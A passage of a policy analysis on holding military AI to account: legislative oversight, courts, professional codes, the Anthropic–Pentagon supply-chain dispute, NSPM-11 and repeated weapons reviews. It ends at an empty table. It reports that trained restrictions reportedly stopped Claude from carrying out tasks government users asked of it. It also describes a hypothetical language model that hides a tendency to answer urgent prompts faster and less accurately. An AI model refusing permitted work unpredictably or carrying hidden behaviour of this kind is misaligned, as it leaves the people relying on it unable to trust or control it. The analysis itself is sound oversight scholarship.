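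The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members that has no power to legislate, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) on 16 September 2026. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The hearing could inform legislators, but the list included no Pentagon officials, and nobody who had approved a target or bought the software was there to account for those decisions.

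Congress can also demand written reports. The number it required from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described using AI to draft a report in five hours, a task that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Drafting with AI may be harmless for a routine spending report, but when the report is about an AI failure, the committee should ask which official checked the facts and can answer questions about them.

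In Britain, the House of Lords appointed a special committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. The committee questioned outside experts and officials, including a defence minister, and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. *Proceed with Caution* recommended, among other things, that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined in its February 2024 reply. The committee could not pursue the matter itself because committees of this kind dissolve once they have reported.

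In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag's defence committee can require the committee to open an inquiry with powers to take evidence. An opposition can therefore start a review without the majority's support, even if the government would prefer to avoid one, although the government can still withhold some secrets.

### Reporting duties in the defence bill

Congress could make some of these answers routine through its annual defence bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the versions that the two chambers were considering that summer:

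- The Senate's version would have created a repository of failures involving autonomous weapons and military AI.
- The House's version would have set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.
- The House also wanted the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software that influences decisions about using force, and to add requirements for audit and traceability.

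An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called extending the directive a "big change". The directive would then cover decision-support systems, which have probably influenced far more strikes than autonomous weapons have. But Just Security notes that most of the Senate proposals behind these provisions focused on technical failures, and few specifically required reports of civilian harm. A repository with that focus would have the same gap as the president's definition of AI incident response.

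The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The summer drafts have no legal force, so anyone who plans to rely on one of these duties needs to check that it is in the final Act. The House of Representatives' copy of the negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), calls for a plan and report on drone formations and autonomous capabilities, which concern future forces rather than past failures. Myers (2026) reports in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* that the draft would also write oversight of the Iran war into law.

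The same bill has a section on implementing GAO's recommendations about technical data for the F-35 fighter. Congress can turn an auditor's advice into a legal duty this way, and could do the same for the AI recommendations that the Pentagon accepted but has not carried out.

### Courts

A court can order the government to produce evidence, and its judgment binds the parties. But it can act only when someone brings a case, and it rules only on the questions the case raises. The Dutch court that ruled on the attack at Chora could make the state pay compensation, but it had no reason to examine how the ministry chose its other targets.

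Secrecy is a further obstacle. The US government can claim that evidence is a state secret, and judges sometimes dismiss a whole case because they cannot try it without that evidence. British courts can hear some secret evidence in closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the interests of the claimant, who is not allowed to see the evidence. This lets the case continue, but a claimant who loses may never learn why.

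Litigation can still reveal facts that nobody was looking for. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer filed a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Just Security, the declaration stated that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in the Maven system, which helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The officer wrote it for the lawsuit, so it is useful evidence that the military used Grok but weak evidence of how well Grok performed.

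### Freedom of information requests

Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release them and can extend that time. Large or sensitive requests often take months or years, and some need a lawsuit, as Khan's request for the assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria did. The agency can withhold properly classified material and suppliers' trade secrets, which together may cover most of what matters about a targeting system.

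An applicant also has to know what to ask for, and the Pentagon is exempt from the requirement that other US agencies submit inventories of their uses of AI, as GAO notes. And the law covers only records that exist. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether the military had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

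Releasing a file provides transparency without holding anyone accountable, but it can give a journalist or a family enough evidence to persuade a prosecutor or a parliamentary committee to start a review.

### Independence and delay

Requested reviews are the best way to find faults that cause no incident of their own. A council can stop meeting without causing an accident, and no unit would have reported that seven posts in Washington were empty. An auditor can also put the same question to ten organisations that rarely share information. Reviewers outside the chain of command can do this without worrying about promotion, although an inspector general may worry about being dismissed.

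The delay is long given how quickly AI changes. GAO surveyed the ten parts of the Pentagon between June and August 2025 and published the results 14 months later. In the meantime the Pentagon had adopted a new AI strategy and gone to war with Iran. GAO updated its summaries of the ten systems to March 2026, but a supplier could have replaced a model several times in that period. Audits are therefore more useful for judging whether an organisation can monitor its software than for judging one version of it.

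Some of the delay is avoidable. GAO briefed the congressional defence committees on its testing audit in May 2026, a month before publication. Auditors could give such briefings much earlier when they find something dangerous. If auditors learn that nobody is monitoring a system already in use, they should tell its commander that day. The requester can help by asking a narrow question, such as which units use a particular model and who checks its errors, and leaving the wider study for later.

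Ignored advice is harder to fix, because an auditor with the power to give orders would share responsibility for the results and could no longer judge them independently. It is better for the auditor to keep advising and for the legislature to set the deadline. A law could require the defence ministry to accept or reject each recommendation within 60 days, name the official responsible and give a completion date. If the ministry missed that date, the official would have to explain the delay to the committee in person. The ministry could still reject bad advice, but it could no longer leave an accepted recommendation open for five years without anyone having to explain why.

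## Reviewing a breach of a professional code or a supplier's terms

Auditors examine how an organisation manages its AI, but they rarely judge the person who signed a particular test report or legal opinion. A professional body can do so if that person's profession has a code of conduct. A supplier's terms of use similarly limit what a customer may do with a model, and they are backed by a contract. Neither has led to much review of military AI so far. No professional body is publicly known to have disciplined anyone over military AI, although some keep their cases confidential. When one supplier insisted on its terms in 2026, the Pentagon stopped buying from it.

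### Who enforces the codes

The table describes the position in the United States. The last row also fits Britain.

| Code | Who may complain | Who decides | Heaviest sanction | Does secrecy block a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' discipline | Anyone can report, and a service member brings the charges | Usually a commander, then a court-martial | Dismissal and prison | Rarely, because military courts can hear classified evidence |
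| Rules for military lawyers | Anyone | The lawyer's service and the state that licensed them | Loss of licence | Often at state level |
| Medical ethics | Anyone | A state licensing board | Loss of licence | Often |
| Engineering licences | Anyone | A state licensing board | Loss of licence | Often |
| ACM and IEEE codes | Individuals, about a member | The society | Expulsion | Often |
| Defence ministries' AI principles | Nobody has a formal right to | Nobody in particular | None of their own | There is no procedure to block |

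Officers face the heaviest sanctions. US military law punishes "conduct unbecoming an officer" and false official statements, so a major who knowingly signed a false test report could go to prison. But most people who build military AI are civilians, and an officer who honestly trusted a poor test has not behaved dishonourably.

Military lawyers must follow the professional rules of both the state that licenses them and their own service, and both sets of rules require competence. A lawyer who approved AI-proposed targets for months without learning what a confidence score meant might be in breach, but the state's investigators would probably lack the security clearance to read the files.

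Military doctors also need a civilian licence. If they use software that ranks the wounded for evacuation, medical ethics still requires them to go by medical need, whichever side a patient fought on. Such duties can be hard to enforce, as a case that did not involve AI shows. John Leso, a US Army psychologist, advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. New York's licensing office declined to investigate him in 2010 because it did not regard this work as practising psychology. The American Psychological Association closed another complaint in 2013, after more than six years, without disciplining him. A board could similarly decide that choosing a model's training data is not practising medicine or engineering.

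Most American software engineers have no licence that could be revoked. State licensing laws commonly exempt people who design products for a manufacturer, and the national licensing exam in software engineering ended in 2019 because few people took it.

Computing societies have codes that fit the work better. ACM, a global society of computing professionals, requires members to be honest and to report signs that a system could cause harm. Under its 2022 procedure, people normally had to complain within 180 days of the alleged breach. The chair of the ethics committee decided whether to take the case, and ACM aimed to finish a preliminary inquiry within six months. A member who rejected the outcome could have a hearing before ACM's council, where a sanction needed a three-quarters majority. Around that time, ACM received only five to ten complaints a year under the code, of which two to five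 were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate.

The 180-day limit is short for AI. If a tester hid a flaw in January and the software first failed in action in September, the limit would already have passed, although the chair could accept a late complaint. IEEE, the main society for electrical and electronics engineers, can also expel members. Anyone can complain about a member of the Australian Computer Society, according to its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*, and the society's disciplinary committee can impose sanctions. But people can write targeting software without belonging to any of these societies.

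Defence ministries' AI principles apply more widely, but they are the hardest to enforce. In a British training case, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a commander orders a strike because software relied on flawed data about civilians. The case describes accountability as shared between the developer and the armed forces, with the commander "ultimately accountable", and says developers who neglect testing may be ethically and perhaps legally liable. However, it names no sanction and nobody who would hear a complaint. A ministry could make its principles easier to enforce by writing them into contracts and staff rules, so that a breach became a contractual or disciplinary matter.

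### An engineer reports a false test result

Suppose a supplier tests object-recognition software on 1,000 images, 200 of them taken in dust. The software is right about 776 of the 800 clear images but only 90 of the dusty ones. The testers leave out the dusty images and report an accuracy of 97 per cent, although accuracy across the whole set is about 87 per cent. An engineer at the company finds out two months before the army is due to field the software in a desert.

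The engineer would normally take the complaint first to a manager or the company's ethics office. On larger contracts, federal rules require the company to tell the inspector general if it has credible evidence of fraud. But the manager may say that leaving out the dusty images was a reasonable technical choice, especially if the test plan never mentioned dust, and the complaint could end there.

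If the engineer complains to ACM, it can discipline the report's author only if the author is a member. The complaint must also describe the facts in detail, and sending ACM classified test data could be a crime. Under the 2022 procedure, ACM could decline or postpone a case if a government investigation was under way or another organisation had a more substantial interest, as the Pentagon clearly would. For safety reasons, ACM could disclose what it learned, so it might warn the army. But it could not stop the army from fielding the software, and expelling the author would not correct the report. Participants also had to destroy their papers once a case was over, so an engineer who might need them for a later inquiry would have to raise this with ACM.

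Protected whistleblower channels are more useful. Federal law protects contractors' employees who take certain concerns to Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who oversee the contract or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. The law doesn't list professional societies or journalists. An engineer needs only a reasonable belief that something is seriously wrong, and the inspector general has cleared staff who can read the test data. Separate rules cover contractors who work for intelligence agencies.

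If the company dismisses the engineer in reprisal, the inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate. The engineer can usually go to court if the department has not ordered a remedy within 210 days. These deadlines protect the engineer's job, but they don't require anyone to check the test before the army fields the software.

The engineer could also sue the company on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep a share of any money recovered. Nira Schwartz, an engineer at the contractor TRW, sued in 1996, alleging that TRW had exaggerated how well a missile-defence program could distinguish warheads from decoys. TRW denied this. A court dismissed the case in 2003 after the government claimed that it involved state secrets. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to investigate whether its staff had reviewed the program honestly for the Pentagon, but the Pentagon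 refused it access to the classified data.

Nothing links the complaint to the decision to field the system. A ministry could give anyone who receives a credible complaint about test results five working days to report it to the official who approves fielding. That official would then have to withhold approval until someone outside the company had repeated the disputed test. Repeating a test on 1,000 stored images might take a day.

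Engineers who see no useful channel may resign, which can attract attention but doesn't oblige anyone to answer. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI over domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy, as Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*.

### Who may limit a model's use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from its contracts with the Pentagon. In early 2026 Secretary Hegseth demanded that it permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk.

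In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but argued that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine records the government may buy without a warrant into a full picture of anyone's life. To the company's knowledge, its exclusions for autonomous weapons and surveillance had not slowed the military's use of its models.

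The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, feared that Claude might refuse a task or stop working during an operation. According to Ma, Claude was the only model authorised on classified systems when the dispute began, so the Pentagon had no ready alternative. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a supplier cannot expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In its view, officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war.

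The Pentagon is most concerned about unexpected refusals. Planners can work around a limit written in a contract if both sides agree on what it means. But Anthropic also trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court added that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure of the model.

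For these reasons, that court upheld the exclusion in September by two votes to one. Anthropic's ability to manipulate how Claude worked was enough, whatever the company's motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

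A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the government had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

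Even if Anthropic won outright, its terms would not bind an unwilling customer. Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Other suppliers will probably consider that before they insist on their own limits.

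### Who may ask how a model was used

The dispute was also about an Anthropic employee asking a counterpart at Palantir how the military had deployed Claude, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* attributes this account to the *Wall Street Journal*. A senior official told Axios that the question had "caused real concerns" because it suggested that Anthropic might disapprove (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Anthropic said that it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners, and Amodei wrote that it had never objected to a particular operation. Hegseth told Amodei that no company could object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

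Outsiders still cannot tell what Claude did in the raid. Sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation itself, but a Semafor columnist wrote in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that it had played "no meaningful role".

A supplier cannot enforce its terms if it doesn't know how a customer uses the model. It may not learn about failures either, even though its engineers are probably best placed to explain them. The Pentagon's reluctance to share this information is understandable, because a supplier that learns of a use it dislikes might withdraw the model. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call this "withdrawal leverage". They also point out that an armed force may be unable to reconstruct why a supplier's model refused a task. Their solution, which they have not tested, is for the state to keep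 its own logs and be able to replace any model.

A contract could require the military to give the relevant logs to supplier engineers with security clearances after any incident that involved the supplier's model, but bar the supplier from suspending the service because of what they found. An inspector general could also check whether the military had kept to any agreed limits and tell the supplier yes or no, without describing the operation.

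### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, requires agencies to ensure that no company has the "capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could have to redesign its service even if it has never interfered with a system. The stated aim is to protect troops and keep their tools available when they matter most.

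The rule should make it easier for investigators to establish which version of a model a unit was using, because the supplier cannot change the model secretly. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can no longer switch the system off and must persuade an official to act. Contracts should therefore name an officer who can suspend the system at any hour, and require that officer to answer a safety warning within a day.

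NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers work these companies do as subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

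The memorandum does not specify how many repetitions make a pattern, or give the company a hearing. The agency that buys the system also judges the supplier. It can end the contract for default, which treats the company as having failed, or for convenience, which requires no fault. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the provision as covering companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The provision does not mention usage limits, but a refusal trained into a model could plausibly count as a capability to prevent its use.

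The policies that suppliers must respect include a ban on using AI for unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls these assurances "lip service". They would be more convincing if a supplier could safely report a suspected breach. The whistleblower law protects a supplier's employees, but a company that complained several times might worry that its complaints would count as a pattern of conduct. The government could remove that risk by stating that a good-faith report to an inspector general or to Congress never counts towards such a pattern.

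## When an approved system must be reviewed again

Deciding whether units should keep using a system requires a review of the system itself, even if a professional society has expelled the engineer who misreported a test or a ministry has dropped the supplier. States that review weapons mostly do so before the first unit receives them. This works well enough for a rifle, but an AI system may change after approval, and people may also learn something about it that the reviewers could not have known.

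### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The reviewers, usually military lawyers, check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers. They also check whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at military targets. To judge the accuracy of an AI-guided drone, they need engineers to help them assess test results, such as how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. The reviewers can attach conditions to an approval, such as allowing troops to fly the drone only over open sea.

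The United States has not joined the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. Kwik reports growing agreement that customary law obliges every state to check at least that its forces can use a weapon lawfully. But few states seem to carry out reviews, and few disclose how they do it.

The article applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. On the narrowest reading, one review shortly before adoption is enough. Many states instead review a weapon at several stages, as Britain does at key milestones in procurement. Early reviews can save money because engineers can still correct the design. But every stage the article lists comes before troops start using the weapon, so it is hard to derive a duty to review the weapon again after that.

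Some states have set their own rules for reviewing approved weapons again. Australia reviews adaptations and modifications of weapons it already has, and Britain reviews a system again if its use or capability changes. Belgium's broader procedure requires a new evaluation if relevant new information becomes available after a review, even if nobody has altered the weapon.

### Software that only recommends

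Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system is a means or method of warfare. Those who think it isn't can point out that the software injures nobody and that a person makes the decision. Armies do not send maps or weather forecasts for legal review, though both affect attacks. But a system that proposes 100 vehicles a day as targets may have more influence over who dies than any single missile, especially if analysts approve its proposals without much checking. Kwik assumes that the duty to review covers such systems, citing the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, but leaves the legal argument aside.

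A government can require the review in its own regulations without settling what the treaty means. It would need to specify which software the requirement covers. Software that ranks people or buildings for attack should go through the same review as a missile, while software that forecasts fuel consumption does not need one.

### The Pentagon's senior review

The Pentagon adds a policy review under DoD Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Among other things, the officials consider whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, whether the weapon stays within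 its limits on time and area, and how realistic the tests were. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review in an urgent military need, but not the legal review. Michael Horowitz, then a senior policy official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover laboratory research or field experiments, according to Breaking Defense.

An approval does not automatically cover later variants of the weapon. Under the 2023 directive, a variant needs new senior reviews before development and before fielding if any of five factors differs so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. The table applies this clause to an imaginary drone approved for destroying radars in a desert.

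| What changes | Example | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Engineers replace the recognition model | The supplier |
| Intended missions | The drone escorts aircraft instead of patrolling alone | Headquarters planners |
| Intended environment | A unit takes it to a coastal city | The unit |
| Intended targets | Planners add the lorries that carry the radars | Targeting staff |
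| Expected countermeasures | The enemy sets up decoy radars | Intelligence officers |

Hardly any of the people in the last column can order a senior review, so each of them needs to know whom to tell.

The clause gives no measure of "substantially". Suppose the supplier updates the model every month, and each update changes its answer on 20 of 1,000 test images. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the model's answers could differ from the approved version's on up to 240 images. Whoever applies the clause should compare each update with both the approved version and the previous month's.

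The five items also omit the operator's role. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack by themselves, although operators reportedly make the final decision. A force could remove that step by changing its orders, without changing the software, the targets or anything else the clause lists. The drone would then be operating as an autonomous weapon and should get a senior review as one, but it would be safer for the clause to mention changes to the operator's role.

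The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, so they have no review to repeat when they change. Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because they attack only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security notes that the directive does not make clear how narrow such a group must be. If an operator selects a formation of tanks and it scatters before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend a staffed site against incoming attacks, which would probably include the interceptor drone at the power station. Engineers still have to test changes to exempt weapons, but the senior officials need not see the results. The House of Representatives' copy of the negotiated defence bill has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons used against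 small drones, which might cover part of this gap.

Decision-support software is outside the directive too. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons without further human intervention. A program that proposes targets for a person to approve would not meet that definition, but the paper also calls for including a much wider category, any agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

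Outsiders have few ways to check how the senior reviews go. The Pentagon was still saying little about them nine months after it reissued the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

In NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year. CSIS calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Before that, the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Horowitz gave that rule as the reason for the 2023 edition.

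The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the date or issued a new version without releasing it. The 2023 edition is the latest that outsiders can read, so they cannot tell whether the clause on variants will remain. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

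The Senate Armed Services Committee's summer draft of the defence bill would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon could then no longer drop it by rewriting a directive. The draft would also make the operational testing office responsible for ensuring the weapons work as expected, in a year when the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Like those in the other summer drafts, these provisions will take effect only if the final Act includes them.

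The Pentagon could review the directive every year without reviewing the weapons. An official could confirm that the wording is up to date without learning that a drone can't recognise the enemy's newest radar. NSPM-11 requires the same yearly check of other AI guidance but sets no date for re-examining any particular system. It also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI, whose accompanying framework required agencies to keep monitoring high-impact AI in use. A new governance policy, also due on 3 September, is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules require continued monitoring, so the new policy could restore that requirement.

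When a policy review raises a standard, someone has to apply it to the weapons already in service. If the 2027 edition of the directive required tests against decoys, an official would need to list the approved weapons that had not been tested this way and schedule a test for each. New models make this harder, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt the most advanced ones quickly. If suppliers release a better model every four months and a review takes six months, a unit must either wait for a model that will be out of date when its review ends or use one whose review is unfinished.

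### When only the knowledge changes

Most rules on repeating a review, including the Pentagon's clause, apply when the weapon or its surroundings change. Kwik argues that an AI system can fail badly without any such change, and gives the two hypothetical cases of the drones and the chat system as examples. In both, the reviewers tested thoroughly and the operators acted in good faith.

The drones' testers had even included typical regional clothing, and missed only the particular angle from which one pattern makes the software misidentify civilians. The flaw was therefore already there on the day of approval. The language model behind the chat system had worked well in tests and earlier deployments, but not even its engineers knew that it had always been able to detect urgency in a prompt and give a faster, less accurate answer. In both cases, people learned something new about a system that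 nobody had altered. Kwik calls this an epistemic transformation, as opposed to a factual one.

This is why it isn't enough to "freeze" a model, meaning to stop it from learning after delivery. Freezing keeps the approved version in use, along with any flaws that the reviewers missed, and it prevents the system from adapting to a new enemy tactic. More testing would find some of the flaws, but a battlefield offers a practically unlimited range of inputs, and image software can fail for reasons that few testers would think of. In one experiment that Kwik cites, researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a cat, and the software identified it as an elephant, although people still saw a cat.

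Kwik's argument applies less clearly to the chat system than to the drones. The officers wrote urgent prompts under pressure, which the testers may not have done. Arguably, then, the operating environment had changed and a clause like the Pentagon's should have applied. But nobody would have invoked it, because nobody knew that the tone of a prompt mattered. A rule on repeating reviews therefore needs a trigger for new information, which the Belgian procedure provides in one sentence.

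### Iterative review

Kwik's remedy has one part for reviewers and another for units in the field. In the reviewers' part, called iterative review, every approval is provisional. An approval records what the reviewers reasonably believed on the evidence they had, and they can revise it as long as the system is in use. They collect data from deployments, including routine mission reviews, without waiting for a complaint, and any new restriction takes effect at once. Drug regulators similarly license a medicine after trials but keep watching for side effects too rare for the trials to detect.

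Kwik doubts that the reviewers would find the drones unlawful, because the error is so rare. They might instead forbid units from flying them in regions where people wear distinctive patterns. Kwik worries more about the language model, because a model that can infer urgency may also react to anger or desperation. The reviewers could reasonably revoke its approval.

Kwik expects such a review to take longer than the month in which both cases unfold. Until the review ends, civilians remain at risk unless commanders act on their own.

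### What commanders should do in the meantime

Units in the field begin their part of the review, assessment in deployment, by monitoring how the system affects civilians. They share what they find with each other as well as with headquarters, because a single unit's reports may not reveal a pattern. A platoon commander who sees one misidentification will probably put it down to bad luck. But eight platoons might each report one, with all eight victims wearing local dress in an area where half the people do. If dress had nothing to do with the errors, the chance of this would be 1 in 256.

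A commander who receives these reports has to act before the next attack, even if the platoon's own drones have never made the mistake, because they run the same algorithm. Kwik compares four commanders:

| Commander | Response | Kwik's judgement | What the response relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops using the drones | Reasonable | Another way to do the job |
| B | Orders more surveillance and flies the drones only where it finds no local civilians | Reasonable | Surveillance that can find civilians |
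| C | Uses the drones only for defence, where no local civilians are present | Reasonable | Knowing that the area is empty |
| D | Flies the drones wherever nobody in distinctive clothing is visible | Unreasonable | A guess about the cause |

Commander D has guessed correctly, but the reports establish only that the victims were local civilians.

Of the three responses Kwik accepts, B's seems the riskiest. Surveillance before the American strikes in Iraq and Syria often missed civilians, so failing to find any is only weak evidence that none are present.

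Kwik thinks the only suitable immediate response is probably to stop using the chat system, because a unit is unlikely to find the cause of the errors quickly. If a skilled technical team then traced them to urgent prompts, the unit could bring the system back with instructions to avoid abbreviations and words such as "faster". But Kwik considers it more prudent to retire the system and test how other emotions affect its answers. Officers under attack would also struggle to write calmly enough to follow the instructions.

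### The law and the cost

Kwik recommends iterative review as best practice but accepts that current law probably does not require it. Critics may object that a provisional approval lets a state field a weapon without knowing that it is lawful. Kwik replies that many lawyers already judge a weapon only by its normal expected use at the time of the review, so a reasonable belief based on the available evidence should be enough. That is persuasive as long as the monitoring takes place, because without it a provisional approval is weaker than an ordinary one.

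The law is firmer about commanders. Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, so Kwik considers it unreasonable for a commander who knows of a danger to carry on as before. But commanders in a force that collects no reports of dangers never learn of them, so they face less legal risk than commanders in a force that collects reports carefully. National regulations can correct this by requiring forces to gather the reports and pass them on.

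Cost is a serious objection to iterative review, which needs permanent staff, a steady supply of field data and people who can update the models. Kwik concedes that states with limited resources may struggle. Rich states may not do much better, as the empty posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division suggest. It would be cheaper for one lawyer and one engineer to read the incoming reports every week and call in the full panel only when a report contradicts something the approval relied on. They would miss some faults, but fewer than if the state never reviewed the system again.

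### Suspending a system and bringing it back

A commander can usually stop a unit's use of a system within minutes, and a regional commander can stop its use across a whole operation. Only the authority that approved the system or the office that manages it can stop its use by units elsewhere that run the same software and have not yet seen the error. The supplier may discover the fault first, but NSPM-11 leaves the decision to officials.

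The American military used more than one of these levels after a V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight people. Air Force Special Operations Command stopped flying its own Ospreys, and on the same day Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the aircraft, grounded all Ospreys. Three months later it allowed flights to resume, with extra maintenance checks and limits on how far crews could fly from a suitable airfield. Officials knew by then which part had failed, but not why. In November 2024 another Osprey nearly crashed after a similar failure, and the services paused flights again.

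The Osprey's return shows the danger of lifting a suspension before anyone understands the cause. It should take little evidence to suspend an AI system and much more to bring it back, because people can die if a real warning is ignored, while a false alarm usually means only some lost days of use. Defensive systems are an exception. Switching off the interceptor might leave the power station open to attack, and Kwik accepts that a commander may consider how critical a system is to the operation. A restriction, such as having a second person confirm each launch, may then be better than a complete stop.

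Before a suspended system returns to full use, engineers should be able to show four things:

1. They can reproduce the failure with the stored version of the model. Otherwise they can't be sure what they are repairing.
2. The correction works on new cases as well as the ones that revealed the fault. For the drones, that means many patterns of clothing seen from many angles.
3. They have looked for related faults, such as a language model's reactions to anger as well as urgency.
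4. The system still passes its original tests, since retraining a model to remove one error can introduce others.

The number of new test images matters. If the corrected software makes no mistakes on 300 new images of local civilians, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. With 3,000 images and no mistakes, the upper limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. The images also have to resemble those the drones will capture, because photographs taken at street level would show little about how well the software works on images taken from the air.

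Somebody independent of the supplier should check these results. The authority that approved the system should decide whether to bring it back, because a commander who is short of drones has a strong reason to accept weak evidence. The authority could return the system to one unit first and have analysts check every identification there for a month. A suspension should not expire on a fixed date, since a slow review would then put the system back into use without anyone deciding it was safe. To prevent the reviewers from leaving the case open indefinitely, the authority could require them to report every 30 days on what they have tested and what is still missing.

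## How long reviews have taken, and which were missed

Armed forces have finished some reviews within days and others only after years, and the delay often had little to do with how hard the facts were to establish. The table compares eight well-documented cases. They are all famous, and most incidents probably attract far less scrutiny, so these cases can't show how often reviews come late or how often software contributes to civilian deaths.

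Only the Vincennes, Patriot and Minab cases are known to have involved automation or AI, and the other five serve only as evidence on timing. Every period runs from the day of the event. "Up to" means investigators may have reached their finding before officials announced it.

| Event | Trigger for the review | Who conducted it | Days to finding | Days to publication | Consequences | Automation or AI |
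|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
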